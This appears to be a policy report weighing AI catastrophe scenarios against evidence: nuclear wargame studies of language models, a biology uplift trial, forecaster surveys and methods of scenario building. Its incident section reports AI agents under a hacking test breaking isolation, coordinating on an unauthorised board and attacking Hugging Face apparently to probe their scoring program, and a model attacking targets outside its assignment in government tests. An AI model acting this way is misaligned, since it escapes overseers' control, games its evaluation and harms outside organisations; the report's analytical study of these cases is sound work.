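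Safeguards can interrupt the sequence at each step. An independent sensor can contradict a false warning, and governments can use a direct line to explain an unexpected alert. A human decision-maker helps only if they have the time, information, training and authority to overrule the system. Otherwise, the Federation warns, they may do little more than approve the system's output.

### Language models as national leaders

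Researchers can study what language models advise in a crisis by giving them fictional scenarios. Studies from 2024 found that the models tended to escalate. Rivera and colleagues observed this in wargames between invented countries, where models used nuclear weapons in rare cases. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced the models these two teams tested.

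In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played every other model six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games used seven crises, some with a deadline. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

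The models often bluffed. They used nuclear weapons without treating them as taboo, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

Deadlines seemed to change behaviour considerably. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. The samples are very small, and GPT-5.2's results imply that it played only four open-ended games, three of them against Claude. But it lost all three of those and won all three games it played against Claude with a deadline, so the opponent alone can't explain the difference.

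The contest may have discouraged compromise. Every game had a winner, and 18 of the 21 ended in a knockout. A real government might prefer an agreement that leaves both sides dissatisfied, but a player probably couldn't win this game by making one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a long game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis or conflict and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the role of decision-maker and varied the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 380,560 responses.

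In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear force most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

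Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt stated that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English.

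Even with identical wording, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Models that usually give the same answer can still produce this result, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). But an official who asks once could easily get a less common answer without knowing it.

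Payne found that models never backed down, while Jensen and colleagues found one that usually advised against any escalation. The studies used different versions of Gemini, but the test format probably matters too. Payne's models spent many turns trying to beat a rival, while the model in the other study answered single questions that listed "no escalation" as an option. A ministry that wants to know how a model will behave should therefore test it in the role it will have.

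### Why a model's choice is not a government's

The simulations are good evidence about these models under these conditions. They show that safety training doesn't reliably prevent a model from recommending nuclear threats, and that a model can behave quite differently after a small change in the question. Both findings matter to anyone buying an AI system for military analysis.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about what governments would do. Unlike a leader, a model has no advisers, allies or voters to make it cautious, and it can't die in the war that follows. The models' training data also contain a great deal of strategic theory and presumably war fiction, so a model may continue a story of escalation because such stories are common. Payne himself considers simulations useful for strategic analysis only when researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

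According to Jensen and colleagues, all the states with nuclear weapons except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control over their use. A model could still influence the decision if staff used it to summarise intelligence or draft the options. Its bad advice could cause an escalation only if it reached the leader and the leader followed it. Neither study measured these steps. An experiment could do so by giving a model's recommendation to half of the officials in a simulated crisis and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

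### Recognising a convergence early

Researchers could write scenarios and tests about AI and nuclear weapons because they already knew the combination might be dangerous, but unfamiliar combinations are harder to spot. In the UK government's interview study, published in August 2025, 20 experts, mostly in cybersecurity, tried to name the technology combinations that would matter most over the next 10 to 15 years.

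The workshop experts struggled, and all the technologies they named were already on lists published by NATO or the European Union. They suggested nine pairs, most often AI with quantum technology, but no groups of three. None of the pairs specifically included nuclear systems.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations. The 20 types of technology that the researchers list from the interviews can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for even a large team to study in detail. The results suggest that a government shouldn't expect a few specialists in one field to identify new convergences. They don't show that nobody can, because the participants were a small group recruited largely from the researchers' own contacts, and the interviews averaged about an hour.

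One participant criticised "flat pack" futures, in which planners put technologies together like furniture, and compared the real future to a building site full of old foundations. Six others mentioned the smartphone, which combined computing, mobile networks, new ways of selling software and new social habits. An analyst who knew all the components might still not have foreseen the smartphone's effects on privacy and security, because these depended on how people used it.

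The experts therefore recommended paying more attention to technologies that are close to deployment, and setting up a long-term group with members from industry, government and several academic fields. Focusing on technologies close to deployment would make harmful combinations easier to recognise but leave less time to act. A government could gain some time by watching for decisions to connect systems. For AI and nuclear weapons, an early-warning indicator might be a contract to link analysis software to a missile-warning network. Such a contract would come before the system was in use, though a rival government might never learn of it.

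### Defensive and stabilising uses

Most of the British study's participants who discussed the question thought AI would be more useful to defenders than to attackers. It could monitor far more network activity than people can and handle the first response to an intrusion. But one participant said that organisations buy intrusion detection systems, get too many false alarms and turn down the sensitivity until the systems are useless. Better detection may therefore depend as much on reducing false alarms as on finding more attacks. Participants also worried that automating routine work would remove the jobs in which new staff learn their skills.

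The Federation of American Scientists suggests using AI to find weaknesses in software, decide which to repair first and sort security alerts. In biology, AI could improve synthesis screening, flag unusual activity in supply chains and help detect outbreaks. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, on safeguards against nuclear misuse of its models.

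AI could help stabilise a nuclear crisis if governments used it to check a warning against other evidence before acting. The same software could speed up a response or give officials more time to question the warning, depending on the procedures for using it. Even a purely defensive system can alarm a rival, as the Chinese repair system did in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario.

The Federation also recommends giving trusted defenders early access to models that could help attackers. Hospitals and power companies could then fix weaknesses before the same capabilities spread. Restricting access delays useful work by everyone else, so the Federation wants clear criteria for access and regular reviews. The choice of defenders is important because a small hospital may need such a model more than a large bank does but have fewer staff to apply for it and use it.

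## How the scenarios compare with experiments, forecasts and incidents

Participants in Munich and in RAND's exercises disagreed about how much AI helps people carry out a biological attack, and the exercises could not settle this. Experiments, surveys of forecasters and one serious incident provide outside evidence on this and some of the scenarios' other assumptions. Most of this evidence concerns biology and cyberattacks, and very little concerns nuclear crises.

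### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI gives beginners access to dangerous biology comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

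The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. Both groups had goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of which they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

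The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though under their model the probability of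 some benefit was about 86 per cent. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the tasks.

The researchers estimate that AI multiplies the chance of completing the whole core sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42, the estimate for a single task, would give a nearly threefold increase for three tasks in a row, but AI did not help equally with all three, as that calculation assumes.

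The trial was also too small for what happened in it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the low rates they actually saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, so they would have missed one about two times in three. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the overall result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a positive trend that isn't statistically significant, which seems fair. (One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. It advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.)

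### Good answers on a screen

Many people had expected a larger effect because AI models already did very well on written tests. According to a METR post (2026) by someone who worked on the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets that had expert scores for comparison, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

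However, the models often did better without the novices. On one virology test, leading experts scored 22 per cent, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People evidently miss much of what a model can do when they don't know what to ask or which answer to believe.

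This was also a problem in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to find AI less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

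One uplift figure measures accuracy on computer tasks and the other measures success at laboratory tasks, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful. Still, they suggest that in 2025 AI widened access to the planning stages of biological work much more than to the practical stages. This is some evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view that language models can put much of the necessary hands-on knowledge into words.

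### Why the trial doesn't settle the pandemic scenarios

KILL-9, the group in the Munich exercise, already had virologists and used biological design tools. Hong and colleagues tested general language models and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Their study, which had a null result for beginners, therefore could not have confirmed or refuted the Munich plot. The same is true of RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, in which the release is an accident and need not involve beginners.

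Even for beginners, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. But each person worked alone for at most 156 hours, while a determined group could share the work and continue for years. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are also out of date, and no repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

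How much AI helps people with training is more relevant to Munich. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that users who have studied biology at university may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The direct evidence in the review is limited and partly old. An OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy when planning a biological threat, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

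The review reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on three kinds of task, one of which involved evading synthesis screening. The Munich participants had thought attackers were most exposed when buying physical material, which is the stage where screening operates. The result is a reason to check whether this stage is still as good a place to stop attackers as the participants supposed, although success in a test doesn't mean an order would get through in practice.

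### What developers and their users have revealed

AI developers test their own models against thresholds for dangerous capability. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one novel weapons, for which a model would have to stand in for extremely specialised experts. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, concluded that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, was also below the higher threshold.

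KILL-9 was a well-resourced group, so Anthropic's remark about such attackers is more relevant to the Munich scenario than the threshold result. A group that already has virologists needs only a model that makes them faster or better, not one that can replace them. These findings are useful, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and a yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold.

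In September 2026 Anthropic also published a report on misuse of its models over the previous eight months. The company had blocked research that may have been related to biological weapons. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber's description is firmer than the headline's "possible efforts". The American radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic acknowledged such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make a pathogen more dangerous.

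These cases support the Munich exercise's assumption that the people to worry about may have scientific training. They give much weaker support to its assumption that AI makes such people more successful. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and none of these users had its newest models, except in a covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities. Anthropic had aimed the older models' safeguards mostly at novices. If trained users are the likelier threat, testing whether beginners can follow dangerous instructions misses part of the problem.

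### The break-in at Hugging Face

There is now a real cyberattack to compare with the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been undergoing a test of their hacking ability.

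METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

RAND's exercises anticipated two features of this case: uncertainty about who was responsible, and the possibility that many agents could act together without anyone directing them. The uncertainty lasts a week in the Robot Insurgency story, and OpenAI identified its agents a week after the real attack ended. A reader in 2025 might reasonably have found the undirected coordination the least believable part of the plot.

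The exercises discussed so far involve hostile states, terrorists, criminals with a stolen or downloadable model, and agents of unexplained origin. None begins with a developer's own test. RAND's Cyber Surprise comes closest, because the Chinese system LING MAO may be acting outside its operators' control, but that system is already in use.

In July, a single company could identify the agents, act to contain them and let outsiders examine what they had written to one another. That made attribution much easier than in RAND's exercises. In another crisis, attribution might be as hard as RAND imagined if the agents belonged to a foreign laboratory that preferred not to share information, or if copies were already running elsewhere.

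The July attack also adds a case from outside the laboratory to the evidence behind the British government's 2026 scenarios, though it was far smaller than the attack in Robot Insurgency. A month before it happened, the Government Office for Science relied mainly on laboratory experiments and theory to describe how AI systems might escape control. In the British scenarios, rogue systems that gather resources appear in Open Frontier, the future in which anyone can download a capable model. The agents in the July attack came from inside a leading developer, so keeping models closed does not remove this danger.

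### Tests of AI hackers

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to measure how readily a model will attack a network on its own. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September 2026 article in The Next Web, describes the institute's pre-release test of OpenAI's newest model. In a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, first compromising a supplier they trusted. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

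That more than fourfold increase makes it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was a freak event. But the targets were simulated, and the public version of the model refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI announced in September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework.

The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also suggests how quickly an exercise can become dated. On one of METR's measures, the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise like the present. If this trend continued, models would by then manage tasks about 7 to 20 times as long (2^(12/4.2) ≈ 7 and 2^(18/4.2) ≈ 20), so RAND's assumption that everything else stays the same is a bigger simplification than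 it looks.

These tests measure attack, so they don't show whether defenders will keep up, which is one of the main differences between the British futures.

### The odds of a human-caused epidemic

None of the pandemic exercises estimated how likely its plot was. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a broader event for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. FRI's memo on the study describes the event as a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths.

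The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several capabilities that were then hypothetical, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models were performing about as well as such teams.

The laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that 1.5 per cent is the current estimate. The experts presumably expected a model with such a score to give people a lot of practical help, but in 2025 it gave beginners little.

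*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes an FRI survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before learning the trial's results, respondents predicted what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
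|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, but the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. Experts may forget how hard their job is for a beginner, and organisers who ask specialists whether a plot is plausible should allow for this.

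The same people also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The answers also moved closer together, perhaps because the respondents had learned something or because people adjust towards a group.

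Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without. The median forecast rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the forecast risk, which makes sense because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were actually repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

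*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a separate estimate for lone attackers only. If AI let another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the added 0.85 per cent gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The 60 million deaths in the Munich scenario are about 40 times as many, so that scenario describes an extreme case of an already unlikely event.

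The Forecasting Research Institute's figures all include accidents as well as attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how often a group like KILL-9 will appear. In its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts expected closed models with stronger safeguards, together with compulsory synthesis screening, to bring the risk back close to the baseline even if AI could let half of non-experts make influenza.

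### A much higher figure from 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report far higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts each rated the kinds of AI risk they knew about, from a list of 24.

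The category closest to the scenarios covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. The experts gave it a 21.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers could vary much more widely. With practical, cost-effective measures, the experts put the chance at 12 per cent. When they could each choose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 per cent chose this one, more than any other.

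FRI's median of 0.3 per cent a year amounts to about 1.5 per cent over five years (1 − 0.997⁵), so the Delphi figure is about 14 times as high. Much of this gap comes from differences between the questions. The Delphi experts considered every kind of weapon and cyberattack, and could count an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, though the losses would have to be about 150 times what NotPetya is thought to have cost Merck.

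The surveys also summarise the answers differently, with FRI reporting medians and Saeri and colleagues reporting means. If five experts give probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent, but the highest answer pulls the mean up to about 2.3 per cent.

Even so, the Delphi numbers are probably too high to take literally. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with countermeasures, which suggests that the format may encourage high estimates. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. The ranking and the effect of countermeasures are more useful. The fall from 21 to 12 per cent gives a rough idea of how much the British "policy off" futures might exaggerate the danger, at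 least in these experts' opinion. It is rough because the researchers left the measures vague, so different experts will have imagined different policies.

### Military technology as seen in 2022

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), an older German study, offers some evidence on the nuclear scenarios. It draws on a survey of 30 experts about 12 military technologies in the United States, Russia and China up to 2040. The experts judged how close each technology was to use on the battlefield and answered 54 questions about its effects on arms races, stability in a crisis and humanitarian principles. They completed the survey before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

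The experts expected all 12 technologies to be usable in war by 2040 and thought their combined effect would be harmful. They expected six of them, including AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare, to make all three things worse. But they expected AI for command, communications and intelligence to improve stability in a crisis, because leaders would have a clearer picture of events. The Federation of American Scientists was concerned about almost the opposite effect, that faster analysis would pressure leaders to act sooner. No crisis has yet shown which effect is more common.

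Probably no more than a dozen people on average judged each technology, so the study is less solid than its roughly 8,000 answers suggest. If all 30 experts had answered all 54 questions on each of the 12 technologies, they would have given 19,440 answers on effects alone. The results also give directions of change rather than probabilities, and most of the period they cover is still in the future.

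The most useful result for convergence in the study by Favaro and colleagues is that the group of technologies with the worst expected effects had few technical features in common. They concluded, as Pauwels had in 2019, that governments should not study technologies one at a time. However, their experts scored each technology separately, and a computer then grouped those with similar effects. Two technologies can both harm stability without making each other's effects worse, and the study did not test what happens when they are combined.

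### Assumptions and evidence

The verdicts below are based on the evidence available by October 2026. "Supported" means that the evidence fits the assumption, though the assumption may still be wrong in other circumstances.

| Assumption in the scenarios | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps beginners with biological planning and analysis | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks | Supported |
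| AI can already replace laboratory skill | With mid-2025 models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI | Contradicted for those models; untested for later ones |
| People with scientific training may try to misuse AI | Anthropic blocked research possibly linked to weapons | Supported, though their aims are uncertain |
| AI makes a trained group much more likely to succeed in a biological attack | Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5; apparently no laboratory trial with experts | Untested |
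| AI agents can coordinate an attack that nobody ordered | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Supported |
| Responsibility for an AI attack is unclear at first | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended | Supported |
| An AI cyber crisis begins with an enemy or a system already in use | The Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own test | Contradicted in this case |
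| A catastrophic AI-assisted epidemic could happen within a few years | Median forecasts of 0.2% to 1.5% a year for any human-caused epidemic of more than 100,000 deaths | Untested |
| AI in military analysis makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous | Expert groups disagree, and there is no real case | Untested |

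## How the choice of method shapes what a scenario shows

The exercises reach different conclusions about AI partly because their organisers asked different people to do different things. The table compares seven of them.

| Exercise | Purpose | Number of futures | Participants | Time horizon | Probability | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauwels, 2019 | Persuade states to anticipate combined risks | One worked attack, plus shorter scenarios | One author | No fixed date | Calls the attack likely, without a figure | Discussed together with harms |
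| UNIDIR, 2023–24 | Find future threats to disarmament | Five | 22 experts, then over 60 people in workshops | 2045 | None | One favourable world |
| UN Global Risk Report, 2025 | Show what cooperation could change | Four | 1,111 survey respondents, the UN Futures Lab and reviewers | 2050 | Ratings for risks, not for futures | AI mostly helps |
| British government, 2026 | Let officials test policies | Five | Officials from 13 departments and agencies, 16 outside specialists | 2030 | Deliberately left out | Some in every future |
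| Munich, 2025 | Find gaps in pandemic prevention | One | 14 | About 18 months ahead | None | AI speeds up vaccine work |
| RAND, 2025–26 | Find what a government would wish it had prepared | Nine crises by October 2025 | 10 to 16 per run | 12 to 18 months ahead | None | Few, mostly as a cost of restrictions |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Give specialists a shared way to think about risk | Three views of AI, plus worst cases | Over 300 | No fixed date | A formula without estimates | Defensive uses |

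None of the organisers estimated how likely their futures were. The time horizon affects how concrete a scenario can be. RAND's crises are set close enough to the present for players to discuss particular agencies and companies, but a few months of progress in AI can make them out of date. UNIDIR's worlds for 2045 will age more slowly, partly because they contain little about any one technology.

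The number of scenarios also affects what an exercise can show. A group with one scenario can examine each step closely but learns nothing about the alternatives. Five scenarios are better for testing a policy, but someone still has to choose them. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a paper on American defence planning, quotes RAND analysts who called any small set of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary" and warned that the way planners sort the scenarios can bias the conclusions. Their alternative was software that generates hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures, including some that seem implausible. This reduces the arbitrariness, but officials cannot discuss a million futures in a workshop.

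### Why detail persuades

A story about the future often becomes more convincing when its author adds a cause or motive, even though each addition makes it less probable. An outbreak that begins with corrupted laboratory data is one kind of outbreak, so it can't be more likely than an outbreak from any cause.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals make this mistake. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the suspension would also happen. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

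Students also rated a specific disaster as more likely than the broader category that includes it. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between the two details. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, the share fell to 29 per cent. This matters for scenario writers because a good scenario consists almost entirely of causal links.

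The forecasters in Istanbul have a partial defence. Each gave only one estimate, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded some of a danger they had overlooked. In that case the mistake was the low estimate, caused by a lack of imagination. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses another objection, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings.

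The objection suggests a better way to question participants. An organiser could ask them to imagine 1,000 versions of the year 2028, then say how many include a large human-caused epidemic, and in how many of those AI contributed to it. This wording makes it obvious that the second number can't exceed the first.

The four-stage chain in Pauwels's work shows how large the effect could be. If each stage has a 30 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain has about a 0.8 per cent chance (0.3⁴). Someone who finds each step fairly believable may think the whole chain is much more likely than that.

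Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied experts' political predictions, found that working through several scenarios can inflate the probabilities people assign to them. For example, a group might find a good story for each of four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and give each a 40 per cent chance. The probabilities would then add up to 160 per cent instead of 100.

### Many unlikely routes

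A low probability for one story is not a good reason to dismiss the kind of event it describes, because that kind of event could happen in other ways. An attacker might corrupt different data, use a different supplier or aim at a different target. If there are 20 independent routes to a similar disaster, each with a 0.81 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)²⁰, or about 15 per cent.

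This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. Many routes might need the same stolen model or the same gap in synthesis screening. If a shared step fails, every route that needs it fails. The next table keeps the 20 routes and the 30 per cent probability for each step but lets the routes share some steps.

| Steps shared by all 20 routes | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
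|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The first | 13% |
| The first two | 8% |
| The first three | 3% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The chance can't rise much above 15 per cent. Even if no two routes could succeed together, the total would be 20 × 0.81 per cent, or about 16 per cent. The main risk of assuming independence is therefore overstating the danger. The number of routes is also a guess, and with five independent routes instead of 20, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

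Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge probability. People who do so tend to think an outcome reached by a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. An exercise can therefore make its own plot seem more likely than it is, and the wider class of events less likely. The Hugging Face attack, for example, took a route that none of the exercises had used.

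### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Danzig argues that defence planners should expect their long-term predictions to fail and prepare accordingly. In 2011, for example, systems for detecting biological attacks looked for a short list of known pathogens, while advances in biotechnology were making it possible for attackers to alter pathogens or create new ones. A better list would not fix this, so Danzig prefers measures that work without a correct prediction, such as a programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, to make vaccines quickly. By his account, the programme had shown that it could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

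Danzig cites Tetlock's 15-year study of 284 experts to show how badly experts predict. The experts answered more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics, and did little better than simple rules for extending past trends. Overconfidence may be one reason. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts almost always calculated their odds as if their own view of the world were correct.

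However, Danzig is mainly concerned with equipment that armed forces will use for decades. His case is weaker for events a year or two away. Flexibility also costs money, so a government still has to decide whether to spend its next million pounds on adaptable vaccine factories or on checking DNA orders.

The strongest argument for numbers is that they can put a list of plausible dangers in order of priority. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that probabilities are clearer than vague words, reveal when people change their minds, and let others check who was right. Forecasters can also improve. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of a control group across four years of tournaments.

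Critics reply that practice on ordinary political questions does not help much with unprecedented catastrophes. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, forecasters have neither past cases to count nor a theory from which to deduce the chance of human extinction from AI. Even *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, which favours quantifying uncertainty, argues that such an estimate differs in structure from the probability that a bridge will collapse. This criticism applies less to a human-caused epidemic or a large cyberattack, since forecasters have at least some related events to start from.

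Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to separate what experts know from what they don't. He uses the example of a six-sided die when someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this proportion the Belief in a star. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so what he calls the Plausibility is four in six. A person who goes only by the sides seen would put the probability at one in three.

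An expert can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by dividing 100 points between evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the points for evidence that it will happen divided by the total points for evidence either way. Lohn applies this method to an earlier survey in which sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. He shows that the two groups could in principle have seen equally little evidence that it would happen.

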